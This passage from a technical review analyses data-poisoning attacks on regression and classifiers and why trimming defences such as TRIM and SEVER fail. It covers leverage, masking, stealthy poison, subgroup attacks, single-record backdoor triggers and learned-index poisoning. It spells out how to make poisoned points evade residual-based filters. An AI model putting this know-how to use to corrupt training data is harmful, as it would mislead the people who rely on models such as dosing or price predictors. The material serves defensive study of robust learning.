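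A defender can sometimes work out an upper limit on the poisoning rate from information outside the dataset. In the warfarin consortium, for instance, records of who supplied each patient's data would show the largest share that any one dishonest member could have poisoned. This limit would not hold if several members colluded or if someone altered the data after the consortium had pooled it.

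## Poisoned points that fit the model well

A defender who knows exactly how many points are poisoned can still discard the wrong ones. TRIM discards the points with the largest residuals, so a poisoned point survives whenever enough genuine points fit worse than it does. An attacker can arrange this by placing poisoned points close to the genuine data, giving them high leverage so that the model shifts towards them, or adding so many that the model fits them. An attack can combine these methods.

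### Leverage

A point's residual is its distance from a model that the point helped to fit. Its error under a model fitted without it is a better guide to whether it belongs with the rest of the data.

Leverage connects the two. Fit the regression without the point, then add the point back with its response set to exactly what that model predicts. The point now lies on the fitted line, so least squares has no reason to change the fit. Next, move the response to its real value, a distance of e. The prediction at that point moves by he, where h is the leverage, because leverage is the rate at which a prediction follows its own response. The gap that remains is

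residual = e − he = (1 − h)e.

Hoaglin and Welsch (1978) give an equivalent formula in *The Hat Matrix in Regression and ANOVA*. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) calls e the predicted residual and describes it as the better measure of performance, because it mimics predicting a new observation.

In the failed run of the five-point example, a leverage of 25/39 turned the poisoned point's error of −5 into a residual of −1.79 in this way. The genuine point (4, 4) was not used in the fit, so its residual of 2.56 was its full error. TRIM therefore compares reduced errors for the points it has kept with full errors for the points it has left out, so it tends to keep the set it already has.

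If c is the largest residual that TRIM will keep, a point with leverage h can lie up to c/(1 − h) from the model fitted without it and still be kept. This distance is 2c at a leverage of 0.5, 10c at 0.9 and 100c at 0.99, and it grows without limit as h approaches 1.

When a point has a leverage of 1, the model fits it perfectly whatever its response. This happens when only one patient record has some gene variant, because least squares can use the variant's weight to fit that record alone. TRIM will not discard such a record once it is in the fit. But Hoaglin and Welsch also show that the response of a point with leverage 1 has no effect on the fitted value of any other training point, so the record harms only predictions for later patients who carry the variant.

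The leverages of all the points in a fit add up to the number of coefficients, provided the data determine every coefficient. In the 2018 house-price tests, TRIM fitted 276 coefficients to the roughly 467 points it kept. Under ordinary least squares, the average leverage could therefore be as high as 0.59. At that leverage, a typical kept point's residual would be only about 40% of its error. A ridge penalty lowers the leverage, which may have helped TRIM in those tests.

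Leverage can make trimming remove the wrong points even when there is no attacker. Hoaglin and Welsch predicted the strength of ten wooden beams from specific gravity and moisture content. The last column below follows from their figures and the formula.

| Beam | Residual | Leverage | Error under the model fitted without the beam |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −0.444 | 0.418 | −0.763 |
| 4 | −0.167 | 0.604 | −0.422 |
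| 5 | −0.250 | 0.252 | −0.334 |
| 6 | 0.450 | 0.148 | 0.528 |

Beam 6 has the largest residual, but removing it changes the coefficients only about a quarter as much as removing beam 1 or beam 4. Beam 4 has only the fourth-largest residual.

### Groups of points with high leverage

Ranking points by e instead of by residual would correct this for a single point, but not for a group. If m poisoned points are identical and each has leverage h, then by the same argument each has residual (1 − mh)e, where e is now the error under the model fitted without any of them. Since mh cannot exceed 1, ten identical points each have leverage of at most 0.1, which may not stand out.

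In the earlier example, 100 genuine points lie at (1, 1) and the line passes through the origin. If there are ten poisoned points at (200, 0) instead of one, each has a leverage of just under 0.1, and together they have a leverage of 0.99975. The line fitted to the genuine points alone misses the poisoned points by 200. The line fitted to all the points misses them by only 0.05, but misses every genuine point by about 1. Leaving out one poisoned point barely helps, because the other nine keep the line almost where it was, and its error at the omitted point is still only 0.06.

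Statisticians call this masking. According to *Approximations to worst-case data dropping* (2024), how much one point masks another depends on their residuals, their leverages and how strongly each point's response affects the prediction at the other. *A Fast Algorithm for Robust Regression with Penalised Trimmed Squares* addresses masking by measuring each suspicious point's leverage against a cleaner part of the data, but this may also delete genuine points with high leverage.

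With ten poisoned points, TRIM succeeds only if its random start leaves out all ten. The chance of this is about 1 in 47 trillion, compared with 1 in 101 for one poisoned point. A search that starts from a single random point, as FAST-LTS would for a model with one coefficient, succeeds ten times out of eleven. The genuine points still have the lowest trimmed loss, so the failure in this case comes from the search, not the objective.

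An exact search can also keep high-leverage outliers. Zuo gives seven points, of which five rise roughly together: (−2, 0.5), (2.5, 2), (3, 2.4), (3.5, 4) and (4, 6). The other two, (5, −0.5) and (5.5, −0.5), are outliers. Zuo reports that the standard R program, set to keep five points, fits a line that follows the outliers, and attributes this to the shortcuts the program uses for speed. But checking all 21 sets of five points shows that the set with the lowest loss also includes both outliers.

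| Points discarded | Slope | Sum of squared errors on the five kept points |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 6) and (−2, 0.5) | −1.18 | 5.97 |
| The two outliers | 0.70 | 6.04 |

The two solutions are almost tied, although one line falls and the other rises. Changing one genuine response from 6 to 5.9 would lower the second sum to 5.69 and reverse the result. *A Cautionary Note on the Method of Least Median Squares* (Hettmansperger and Sheather, 1992) describes this instability in a related method, which minimises the median squared residual. When two halves of the data fit about equally well, slight changes to points near the centre can make the solution jump from one half to the other. An attacker who can create such a tie therefore needs only a small further change to break it.

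### Numbers

Even with no unusual leverage, enough poisoned points will pull the model towards them and away from the genuine data. The simplest case is a model that predicts one number for everybody. Suppose the genuine responses have a standard deviation of s, and all the poisoned ones lie a distance D from the genuine average. At a poisoning rate of r, least squares predicts a value rD from the genuine average. The mean squared residual is then s² + r²D² for the genuine points and (1 − r)²D² for the poisoned ones. The two are equal when

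r = (1 − s²/D²)/2.

| Distance of the poison, in genuine standard deviations | Poisoning rate at which the two mean squared residuals are equal |
|---|---|
| 4 | 47% |
| 2 | 38% |
| 1.5 | 28% |
| 1.25 | 18% |
| 1 | 0% |

Very distant poisoned points must be almost a majority before their mean error matches that of the genuine points, while those within one standard deviation fit better than the average genuine point from the start. Carnerero Cano (2024), in the doctoral thesis *Indiscriminate data poisoning against supervised learning*, calls the number of poisoned points needed to equalise the two mean errors "poisonability" and determines it for linear regression. This number is only a rough guide to when TRIM fails, because TRIM ranks individual points and some genuine ones always fit much worse than average.

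A trimmed-loss defence can fail at a lower poisoning rate when the genuine data follow a sloping line than when they follow a flat one, because the attacker can gather the poisoned points at one end. In their 2026 synthetic test, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues found that TRIM began to miss poisoned points at a poisoning rate of about 24%. The genuine data followed y = 0.8x, with x spread evenly between −5 and 5 and a noise standard deviation of 1.2.

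A short calculation gives nearly the same threshold. Suppose all the poison sits at x = 5, a distance D below the true line, and ignore the noise. With α poisoned points per genuine one, the poisoned points have residuals of size D/(1 + 4α), and genuine points at x = 5 have residuals of size 4αD/(1 + 4α). The factor 4 is 1 + 5²/(25/3), where 25/3 is the variance of x. Once α exceeds 0.25 (a poisoning rate of 20%), the genuine points at that end have larger residuals than the poison.

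At a poisoning rate of 20%, TRIM discards some genuine points at the crowded end, but it also discards much of the poison, so the next fit is better. In a pass-by-pass calculation for a large dataset, TRIM recovers at poisoning rates up to 24.8%. Above that, the first pass removes some of the poison, but later passes let it back in. The calculation puts all the poison in one spot and has no noise, so the close match with 24% is partly luck. An exact solver would still succeed in this noise-free case, because the genuine points fit the true line perfectly.

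### Position

Poisoned points close to the genuine ones can have small effects that add up, and trimming can magnify those effects. This weakens the argument by Jagielski and colleagues that such points can safely remain because each contributes little to the attack.

This example again uses a model that predicts a single number, so the least-squares answer is the average of the training values. The genuine values are −3.5, −2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and 3.5, and their average is 0. The attacker adds two values of 2.2, well inside the genuine range. With no defence, the estimate is 0.44.

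The defender knows that two of the ten values are poisoned, so TRIM keeps eight. The average of all ten is 0.44, and the values farthest from it are −3.5 and 3.5. Dropping both raises the average to 0.55. Now −2.5 is 3.05 away and 3.5 is only 2.95 away, so TRIM restores 3.5 and drops −2.5. The average rises to 1.30, and further passes change nothing. Starting from any of the 45 possible subsets of eight values gives the same answer.

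| Values discarded | Estimate | Sum of squared errors on the eight kept |
|---|---|---|
| 2.2 and 2.2 (the poison) | 0 | 42.0 |
| 3.5 and 2.5 | −0.20 | 32.9 |
| −3.5 and 3.5 | 0.55 | 24.8 |
| −3.5 and −2.5 | 1.30 | 19.7 |

Restarts and exact solvers cannot help here, because the poisoned fit's trimmed loss of 1.30 is the global minimum. The correct set of eight has more than twice that loss, so a defender who compared the two would choose the poisoned fit.

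The attack does its damage mainly by making TRIM discard genuine values from one side. The six genuine values that remain have an average of 1.00, and the two poisoned values raise the average by only another 0.30. The MSE on all eight genuine values is 5.25 for the clean estimate, 5.44 with no defence and 6.94 after trimming.

Theorem 2 of the TRIM paper still holds, even though the defence has tripled the error in the estimate. With L = 5.25 and α = 0.25, the theorem guarantees an MSE of at most 7.0 on some set of six genuine values, and the MSE on the six that TRIM kept is 3.01.

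Evenly spread data favour the attacker in this example. Any six consecutive values among the eight genuine ones have the same sum of squares about their own average, 17.5. The middle six therefore fit no better than the six at either end, so a little poison is enough to determine which values trimming keeps.

Poison moves the estimate less when the genuine values are concentrated in the middle, but the problem remains. Suppose the genuine values are normally distributed and the defender keeps the share k that lies within c standard deviations of the estimate. If the estimate drifts to the right, the range of kept values moves with it, gaining values on the right and losing values on the left, which pulls the estimate further right. A small amount of poison inside the range therefore moves the estimate 1/(k − 2cφ(c)) times as far as it would move the plain average, where φ is the standard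 normal density.

| Share discarded | Cut-off, in standard deviations | Effect of surviving poison, relative to no trimming |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.64 | 1.8 times |
| 20% | 1.28 | 2.9 times |
| 40% | 0.84 | 7.8 times |

The same factors apply to the weights of a linear regression if the noise is normal and independent of the features. Heavier trimming stops the attacker from using distant points but gives nearby points more influence.

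*When Does Trimming Help Conformal Prediction?* (2026) examines trimming in a neighbouring field, where analysts use past errors to put ranges around predictions. It finds that the benefit depends on the share of contaminated points that trimming keeps, compared with the share of clean ones. In the example above, TRIM keeps all the poisoned values and 75% of the genuine ones, so the poisoned share rises from 20% to 25%. The paper also concludes that a good test for suspicious points should be unrelated, on clean data, to the quantity the analyst wants to estimate. TRIM cannot meet this standard because it selects points by the same residuals that determine the fit.

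Experiments with ordinary outliers show the same weakness when the outliers lie close to the genuine data. In *Calibrated Very Robust Regression*, Riani, Atkinson and Perrotta (2011) moved a cloud of 30 outliers in steps past 100 genuine points and ran 100 simulations at each position. They compared least trimmed squares with four other methods designed to withstand up to 50% outliers. When the outliers were far away, no method was noticeably biased. When the two groups had the same centre, all five methods underestimated the slope on average, and least trimmed squares was one of the two worst.

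When the outliers were in those central positions, the methods detected none of them, because the estimates were already so distorted that no point stood out. Riani and colleagues point out that the 50% figure describes what happens as the outliers move infinitely far away. It gives little protection against an attacker who has no reason to move them there.

### Attacks that trade damage for stealth

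Research on classifiers had already shown that filters can fail badly against attacks designed to evade them. In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, such attacks raised the error on a spam-detection dataset from 3% to 24% with only 3% poisoned data. They were designed to get past common filters, including ones based on training loss.

In January 2026, Carnerero-Cano and colleagues published the fullest test of this kind for regression. Their attacker balances damage to the model against the risk of detection, measured by how far the poisoned points lie from the predictions of a model trained on clean data. With a weight of 1 on damage, the attacker ignores the risk of detection. At 0.3, the attacker gives up some damage for stealth, and at 0.1 stealth dominates.

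The team attacked linear models on all four datasets, and small neural networks with two hidden layers on the loan and heart-disease data. The poisoning rate ranged from 0% to 45%, and each poisoned point replaced a genuine one. They averaged the results over ten random splits of the data.

Each defence's score is the amount by which it reduced the test error compared with no defence. A negative score means that the defender would have done better to train on all the data.

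Huber's loss did poorly on every dataset except the appliance data, however the attacker balanced damage against stealth. TRIM and SEVER became less useful as the poisoning rate rose, and most defences had negative scores against attacks that prioritised stealth.

Neural networks were harder to protect than linear models. Poison raised their error more, and the defences reversed less of the increase.

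Hiding poisoned points may take little effort. In a small synthetic example, the team only limited how extreme the poisoned points could be. TRIM then discarded several genuine points and none of the poisoned ones, and its line was noticeably farther from the clean line than the undefended model's. Trimming fails in the same way in the ten-number example above.

### How far to trust the negative scores

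The main weakness of the tests on real data is the fixed 40% rejection rate, which Carnerero-Cano and colleagues chose because their attacks used poisoning rates of up to 45%. At a poisoning rate of 10%, even a defence that ranked the points perfectly would discard a third of the genuine points along with the poison.

This over-trimming does more harm when the dataset is small. With normally distributed errors and no poison, rejecting 40% of the points makes the variance of the fitted coefficients about 7.8 times as large, the same factor as in the table of surviving poison. For a linear model with k coefficients and N training points, the expected test error rises from about (1 + k/N) times the noise variance to about (1 + 7.8k/N) times. The last column below shows the result for each of the four datasets.

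| Dataset | Training points | Features | Approximate rise in test error from over-trimming clean data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loans | 3,361 | 88 | 17% |
| Heart disease | 1,599 | 28 | 12% |
| Boston house prices | 253 | 13 | 35% |
| Appliance energy | 9,868 | 16 | 1% |

These figures are rough, and skewed errors or a model of the wrong form could make them much larger. They suggest that over-trimming could account for much of any small negative score at low poisoning rates on the first three datasets. On the appliance data, over-trimming should have very little effect unless the errors are far from normal.

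Over-trimming also makes stealthy poison more dangerous. If 20% of the points are poisoned and the defender rejects 40% of the data, all of it genuine, the poisoned share of the remaining data is 20/60, or 33%. If 30% are poisoned, the share is 50%. A defender who rejected only as many points as were poisoned would face shares of 25% and 43% in the same worst case.

But over-trimming cannot explain why the defences got worse as the poisoning rate rose, because the excess shrinks as the true rate approaches 40%. It also does not affect the synthetic test with the 24% threshold, where TRIM discarded the correct number of points. At 45%, the defences discarded too few points and would have kept poisoned points amounting to at least 5% of the original training set.

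Carnerero-Cano and colleagues gave the attacker the training data, which few outsiders would have, and a clean model for judging the risk of detection. But the attacker did not know which defence the victim would use, and planned the attack against an undefended model. As with the 2018 tests, an attacker who expected TRIM might do more harm.

Even when the score is negative, a stealthy attack can leave the defender with a lower error than an attack aimed only at damage. In every dataset, stealthier poisoned points did less damage to the undefended model, so the score is relative to a lower starting error. Suppose an attack aimed only at damage produces an undefended error of 0.10 and a stealthy one produces 0.04. If TRIM makes the second error 25% worse, the result is 0.05, half the undefended error under the first attack. TRIM could therefore be worthwhile if it forces the attacker to settle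 for doing less damage. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues nevertheless found that the stealthy attacks caused significant errors.

In the road-network study by Zhang and colleagues, trimming also did worse than no defence against small false shifts. This supports the main finding without the problem of over-trimming. But they corrupted 40% of the responses, so the study does not show that a stealthy attack on a small share of the data would be enough.

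## Poisoning aimed at a subgroup or a single prediction

A targeted attacker wants to cause specific mistakes that barely affect average error, such as a wrong dose for carriers of one gene variant or a wrong price for one house. *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* (2025) gives the example of a business that adds fake likes and comments to a social network's training data to push its content towards certain users without disrupting the whole system.

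The main regression studies tested only indiscriminate poisoning, which aims to raise average error (Jagielski et al., 2018; Müller et al., 2020; Wen et al., 2020; Carnerero-Cano et al., 2026). Carnerero-Cano et al. report that a 2021 attack by Weerasinghe et al. on regression with non-linear features had the same aim. None of these studies shows how well TRIM works when an attack targets a small group.

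### Six false carriers

Suppose 5 of 100 genuine patients carry a rare gene variant. The model has only a constant and a weight for the variant, so it predicts the average dose among carriers for each carrier and the average among non-carriers for everyone else. An attacker adds six carrier records, all with the same dose, which differs from the genuine carriers' average by δ. The difference δ is large compared with the ordinary variation between patients.

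With no defence, the carriers' prediction is the average of 11 records, six of them false, so it moves by 6/11 of δ. If genuine carriers need 20 mg a week and the false records give 40 mg, the prediction rises to about 31 mg.

A defender who knows that six of the 106 points are poisoned keeps 100. If the defender drops the six false records, the total squared error is the ordinary scatter of the 100 real patients. If the defender instead drops the five genuine carriers and the worst-fitting other patient, the error comes from only 94 patients, because the false records agree perfectly with one another and add none. The second choice has the lower trimmed loss, and it moves the carriers' prediction by the full δ, to 40 mg.

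TRIM usually reaches this solution within a few passes. In a fit to all the data, the false records have residuals of 5δ/11 and the genuine carriers have residuals of 6δ/11. TRIM drops the five genuine carriers and one false record, and the next fit matches the false records exactly. About one random start in seven leads to the correct model because it omits enough of the false records. But a defender who tries several starts and keeps the model with the lowest trimmed loss will choose the poisoned one.

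Theorem 2 of the TRIM paper still holds. With α = 0.06, it covers exactly 94 genuine patients, and the 94 that TRIM kept have a low error. None of them carries the variant, so the bound on the coefficients does not limit the variant's weight.

Across all 100 genuine patients, the mean squared error rises by only 0.05δ². If δ is three standard deviations of the ordinary scatter, the increase is about 45%, which a defender with clean test data would probably notice. With 1,000 genuine patients but still only five carriers, the same six poisoned records would make up 0.6% of the training data and raise the error by about 4.5%. Collecting more data therefore makes the attack harder to notice unless it brings in more carriers.

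The result depends on how many false records there are compared with genuine carriers. In the table, the defender always knows the number of false records.

| False records | Shift with no defence | Records left out at the lowest trimmed loss | Shift after trimming |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.44δ | The 4 false records | 0 |
| 5 | 0.50δ | The 5 genuine carriers | δ |
| 6 | 0.55δ | The 5 genuine carriers and 1 other patient | δ |

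With four false records, the defender can leave out only four points. Keeping the false records would leave at least one genuine carrier beside them, adding 0.8δ² to the total squared error, so discarding them gives a much lower error. With five, the defender can discard either all the false records or all the genuine carriers, and the resulting errors differ only by the scatter of the genuine carriers. Keeping the false records gives a slightly lower error because they have no scatter. With more than five, the attacker has a majority among the carriers, and trimming moves the prediction all the way to the attacker's target, when the attack would otherwise have moved it only about halfway.

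Overestimating the number of false records does not help. If four of the nine carrier records are false and the defender discards nine points, a first fit to all the data gives every carrier a residual of 4δ/9 or 5δ/9. TRIM then drops all nine carriers, genuine and false, and has no data left on the variant.

The attack works this well because the model can treat carriers separately. Without a weight for the variant, the six false records would have to outweigh all 100 patients, and TRIM would usually discard them.

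### Local majorities in classification

*Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks* (Jagielski, Severi and colleagues, 2020) studies the same problem for classifiers. It proves an impossibility result for learners that label each group using only that group's data. If n training points come from k separate groups, at most n/k false points are enough to make such a learner return the clean model less than half the time.

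If n data points are divided into k groups, the smallest group has at most n/k points, so an attacker can match each one with a mislabelled point. This is the 50% limit on robust regression applied within one group. With 10,000 points in 100 groups, the attacker needs at most 100 mislabelled points, or about 1% of the data. The theorem covers only fully automatic defences. The team suggest that a carefully annotated validation set might expose an attack if the defender knows which groups to check.

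Researchers attacking real classifiers chose a target group either by known attributes, such as age and race, or by clustering a neural network's representations of the data. They then added examples from the group with the wrong label. Adding 126 mislabelled images to a training set of 25,000 small images raised the error in one group by about 74 percentage points. Attacks of this kind on the same model raised the error outside the target group by an average of only 1.3 points.

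The team tested an extension of TRIM that ranks training examples by classification loss. They gave it the exact number of false points and allowed at most five passes. In a synthetic example with three groups of 20 genuine points, they added 30 false points to one group. TRIM discarded genuine points from that group instead of the false ones and made the damage worse, as in the example of the six false carriers.

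The results on real data were mixed. The table shows results for a classifier that predicts gender from photographs of faces. The team retrained only the last layer of an existing neural network. Each cell lists the increase in error, in percentage points, for four target groups. The groups may differ between rows because the team chose the worst-affected ones at each attack size.

| False points per genuine group member | No defence | TRIM |
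|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 16, 12, 12, 12 | 1, 12, 3, −7 |
| 1 | 26, 18, 18, 14 | 16, 18, 15, 6 |
| 2 | 48, 31, 29, 24 | −2, 6, 19, 26 |

TRIM mostly succeeded in the first row, as a simple majority rule predicts, cutting the average damage from 13 points to 2. The same rule predicts failure in the last row, but TRIM removed nearly all the damage in two of the four groups there, probably because these groups are less separate than the carriers were. The retrained layer uses the same weights for all faces, so genuine images outside the group also conflict with the false labels. Small differences in the table mean little, since a group had only about 60 test images on average.

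On film reviews, with two false points per genuine group member, TRIM did not reduce the damage to a partly retrained language model, and reduced the damage to a fully retrained one by only about 8%. The attacks were generally more effective on larger models, which the team suggest may learn more specific rules for each group.

Average results can also hide the cases easiest to attack. In *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) criticise the usual practice of averaging success rates over randomly chosen targets. They use information from a clean model to predict which examples are easiest and hardest to poison, so that defenders can protect the vulnerable ones first.

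### How many records support a prediction

For linear regression, a short formula shows which predictions are easiest to move. Li, Lai and Cui (2020), in *Optimal Feature Manipulation Attacks Against Linear Regression*, give the exact effect of adding one point (x₀, y₀) to an ordinary least-squares fit:

new coefficients = old coefficients + Ax₀e/(1 + x₀ᵀAx₀).

Here A is the inverse of XᵀX, X is the table of genuine features, and e is the old model's error at the new point. Suppose the attacker wants to change the prediction at an input t and adds k identical records there. By the same algebra, the prediction moves by

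kve/(1 + kv), where v = tᵀAt,

and each false record has a residual of e/(1 + kv). In the carrier example, v is 1/5 and k is 6, which gives the shift of 6/11 found above. In general, 1/v acts as the number of genuine records supporting the prediction, and the false records outweigh them when k is greater than 1/v.

At a genuine training point, v is the point's leverage, so the average of v over the training points is the number of coefficients divided by the number of points. With 168 coefficients and about 5,700 patients, the full warfarin dataset has an average of 0.03, so a typical prediction has the support of about 34 records. In the 2018 house-price tests, the average leverage could be as high as 0.59, so two false records could outweigh the genuine support for a typical house. Ridge and LASSO penalties would change these figures.

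The prediction shifts by kv times the residual of each false record. If c is the largest residual that TRIM keeps, the attacker can shift the prediction by up to about kvc before TRIM drops the false records. If the warfarin consortium had 59 contributors, the average one supplied about 97 records, enough to shift a typical patient's prediction by almost three times c. TRIM would probably drop the false records if the attacker tried for a larger shift, because many genuine records support a typical patient's prediction and TRIM cannot remove the conflict by dropping a few of them, as it does with the five carriers.

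Predictions for unusual inputs are easier to move. At an input unlike any in the training data, such as a new combination of age, weight and other drugs, v can be greater than 1. Suppose v is 9 and the genuine responses have noise with standard deviation σ. One false record with an error of 8σ then moves the prediction by 7.2σ, but its own residual is only 0.8σ. With 100 genuine points, their mean squared error rises by

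ve²/(100(1 + v)²) = 0.058σ².

An exact solver would probably keep this record too. Including it adds e²/(1 + v) = 6.4σ² to the total squared error. The largest of 100 normally distributed residuals is typically about 2.7σ, so dropping that genuine point instead removes about 7.3σ².

### Changing one coefficient

An attacker may also want to change how people interpret a model. Reducing a coefficient to zero makes a feature look irrelevant, and reversing its sign makes a harmful factor look beneficial. Li and colleagues work out the best single point for changing a chosen coefficient when the point's length is limited. They define length as the square root of the sum of the squares of the point's features and response.

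They tested their method on 536 records of stock returns, using seven international indexes to predict the Istanbul exchange. One added point with a length of at most 0.2 greatly changed the fourth coefficient. It was much more effective than the best of 10,000 random points of the same length, but it also noticeably changed some of the other coefficients.

A second version of the attack penalises changes to the other coefficients. With a length limit of 1, one point reduced the sixth coefficient to zero and left the others essentially unchanged. If the returns are recorded as fractions, a point of length 1 spread evenly over the eight numbers would represent a move of about 35% in every index. A simple check on the feature values would catch that, even if the residual looked normal. The experiments described did not include a trimming defence.

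### A trigger that leaves other predictions unchanged

In a backdoor attack, the poisoned model makes the attacker's chosen prediction only when an input contains a particular pattern, called a trigger. Tests on ordinary inputs may therefore show little or no loss of accuracy. *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* (2026) describes inputs with the trigger as a subgroup that the attacker has created.

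*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (Peinemann, Arnold and colleagues, 2025) proves that one false record can be enough for a backdoor attack. The simplest case uses a direction in which the genuine data never vary, such as a column that is zero for every patient. A false record with a non-zero value in that column gives it a weight, but predictions for genuine patients do not change because their value there is zero. The attacker can later enter a value in that column to obtain a chosen prediction.

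A residual test has little chance of finding such a record. Under ordinary least squares, the record has a leverage of 1 and therefore no residual. A ridge penalty leaves a nonzero residual that shrinks as the false value grows. By the paper's formula, with the penalty setting and the largest response both equal to 1, a false value of 3 leaves a residual of 0.1. If features must stay between 0 and 1, nine identical records with a value of 1 have the same effect.

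Peinemann and colleagues also extend the attack to data with no unused direction. The attacker chooses a random direction and makes the false record long enough to outweigh the genuine data in that direction. They tested this with ridge regression on two datasets of about 2,000 training records each, one of voice measurements from people with Parkinson's disease and one of measurements of abalone, a shellfish.

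One false record was enough on both datasets, and the error on ordinary inputs did not rise significantly. The attacker had to query the poisoned model to set the trigger precisely, though estimates from the recorded responses worked almost as well when the model fitted closely. On the Parkinson's data, the false record was no longer than the longest genuine one, so a limit on length would not have excluded it. The team explicitly left open whether a defence could detect the attack.

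### Reversing a study's conclusion

An attacker can also target a single estimate, such as the effect of a treatment. *Data-Poisoning Audits for Causal Effect Estimation* (Kim, 2026) examines a common method that combines regression predictions with a correction based on each patient's residual. The correction divides the residual by the probability that a similar patient would receive the same treatment. If only 2% of similar patients receive a treatment, the correction multiplies a treated patient's residual by 50.

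Kim simulated a study of patients from two sites in which the true effect was 0.5. The attacker could add at most five records, with no more than three from one site and two from one contributor. Two added records were enough to turn the estimated effect negative if the analyst kept the existing regression models, but four were needed if the analyst refitted everything. Trimming ranks records by their unweighted residuals, so it could keep a record whose modest residual has a large effect on the estimate.

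An attacker may only need to delete or duplicate existing records. *Poisoning Bayesian Inference via Data Deletion and Replication* (2025) tests such an attack on a trial of small loans to 16,560 businesses in Mexico, analysed with a linear regression of profit on whether a business was offered a loan. The attacker wanted the loans to appear to raise profits. After changes to 20 records, or 0.12% of the data, the estimated effect was 6.28, with a 95% credible interval from 0.02 to 12.43. Trimming cannot restore a deleted record, and it cannot distinguish a duplicate from the original because the two have the same residual.

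### Learned database indexes

Concentrating the poison locally can also help an indiscriminate attack. A database index records where to find each item. A learned index replaces part of the usual search structure with a model that predicts an item's position from its key, such as a salary or an ID number. One common design divides the sorted keys among many small linear regressions. A less accurate prediction makes the database search more memory locations.

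*The Price of Tailoring the Index to Your Data* (Kornaropoulos, Ren and Tamassia, 2020) showed how an attacker can slow a learned index by adding keys before its models are trained. The response is a key's rank in the sorted list, so the attacker cannot choose it freely. But each added key raises the rank of every larger key by one, which also changes the responses of genuine points.

The attacker can give the most vulnerable regressions up to two or three times the average number of false keys. At an overall poisoning ratio of 0.1, one regression with 1,000 genuine keys could receive 300 false ones. On synthetic data, the attack raised the index's MSE by up to 300 times, and that of a single regression by up to 3,000 times. On real salary and location data, the index's MSE rose by 4 to 24 times.

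Kornaropoulos and colleagues did not run TRIM, but they expect it to fail for two reasons. It would be very slow because it would have to recalculate the ranks whenever it removed keys. The attack also places most false keys in dense areas among genuine ones, so they believe TRIM could not remove them without also removing many genuine keys. Even identifying every false key correctly might not solve the problem. If those keys remain in the database, they still take up positions, and a model trained as if they were absent would predict the wrong locations for genuine keys.

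## Defences that look at more than the size of the error

An attacker can keep a poisoned point's residual small by giving the point high leverage or by making poisoned points outnumber clean ones in one region of the data. Other defences therefore also use the point's features, its neighbours, the model's uncertainty or a few trusted records. Certified regression leaves poisoned points in the training data and proves a limit on how far a given number of them can move a prediction.

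### SEVER: residuals multiplied by features

*Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2018) scores each point by its gradient, which shows how the loss on that point would change if the model's parameters changed. In linear regression, the gradient is, apart from its sign, the residual multiplied by the features, so a point with a small residual can still get a high score if its features are extreme.

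1. Fit the model to the points that remain.
2. Compute each point's gradient and subtract the average gradient.
3. Find the direction in which these gradients vary most.
4. Score each point by the square of its gradient's length along that direction.
5. If the scores add up to less than a threshold, stop and return the model.
6. Otherwise, draw a random number between zero and the highest score, remove every point that scores at least that much, and go back to step 1.

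A point's chance of removal is its score divided by the highest score. On average, SEVER therefore removes more poisoned points than genuine ones whenever the poisoned points account for more than half of the total score. Unlike TRIM, it never restores a removed point.

In the earlier example where TRIM almost always fails, with 100 genuine points at (1, 1) and ten poisoned ones at (200, 0), the residuals are about 1 for the genuine points and 0.05 for the poisoned ones. Multiplying them by the features gives gradients of size 1 and 10, and scores of 1 and 100. SEVER removes all ten poisoned points in the first round, with a 1% chance of removing the genuine points too.

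This works because the gradients in a least-squares fit add up to zero. If poison has moved the model, the genuine gradients no longer cancel one another, and the poisoned ones must make up the difference. Suppose the genuine gradients have an average of size g in some direction and the poisoning rate is ε. The poisoned gradients must then have an average of size g(1 − ε)/ε, which is four times g at a rate of 20% and 19 times g at 5%. The mean squared gradient in that direction is at least g²(1 − ε)²/ε. If SEVER stops because this is no more than cσ², where σ² limits the variance of the genuine gradients and c is a constant, then

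g ≤ σ√(cε)/(1 − ε).

This bound does not depend on the number of features. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove a result of the same order, σ√ε, which holds with probability at least 90%. They assume that the genuine gradients have limited variance in every direction, whatever the model's parameters. Their bound on the coefficients of a linear regression has further conditions, including a sample of order d⁵/ε² points and noise that is independent of the features. For the warfarin data, which has 167 features, d⁵ alone is about 130 billion.

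In theory, the defender needs to know σ instead of the number of poisoned points. But in their experiments, Diakonikolas and colleagues used a simpler version that removes a fixed share of the points in each of four rounds. They based this share on the true amount of poison and discarded about twice as many points as the attacker had added.

Their attack on ridge regression makes the model predict zero for every input. The poisoned points all have nearly the same features, which are a multiple of the sum of each genuine point's features times its response. They also share one small response, whose sign is opposite to that of the multiple. At a weight of zero, their gradients then cancel the genuine ones. The attacker can shrink the residuals by enlarging the features, and can balance the two so that neither stands out.

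The SEVER paper did not test TRIM. The tested defence most like TRIM removed the points with the largest losses over the same four rounds as SEVER, without letting any return. On a drug-discovery dataset with 410 features and a poisoning ratio of 0.1, SEVER had a test MSE of 1.42, compared with 1.51 to 2.33 for the rival methods and 1.23 for a model trained on clean data. Most of the rivals did worse than no defence, because they mostly removed genuine points. SEVER's error stayed fairly small even when the researchers tuned the attack against it.

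SEVER could detect some poison only after it had removed other poison. In a test on spam classification, several poisoned emails had a gradient of zero because the distorted model classified them correctly. With 3% poison and two rounds of removal, the error was 13.5% under the worst attack. A third round reduced the error to 7.4% or less on the six attacks that two rounds had not handled well.

When the model has only a constant, the gradient adds nothing to the size of the error, because the single feature is always 1. In the earlier example with ten numbers, removing the highest-scoring value twice discards −3.5 and then −2.5, which gives the same estimate as TRIM, 1.30. The version with a threshold can do less harm because it doesn't have to discard p points. The two poisoned values reduce the variance of the data from 5.25 to 4.97, so a defender who knew the genuine variance would remove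 nothing and keep the undefended estimate of 0.44.

A local majority also defeats SEVER. In the example with five genuine carriers of a gene variant and six false ones, all the carriers have the same features, so their gradients differ only through their residuals. The genuine carriers have the larger residuals, so SEVER removes them first.

### Distances to neighbouring points

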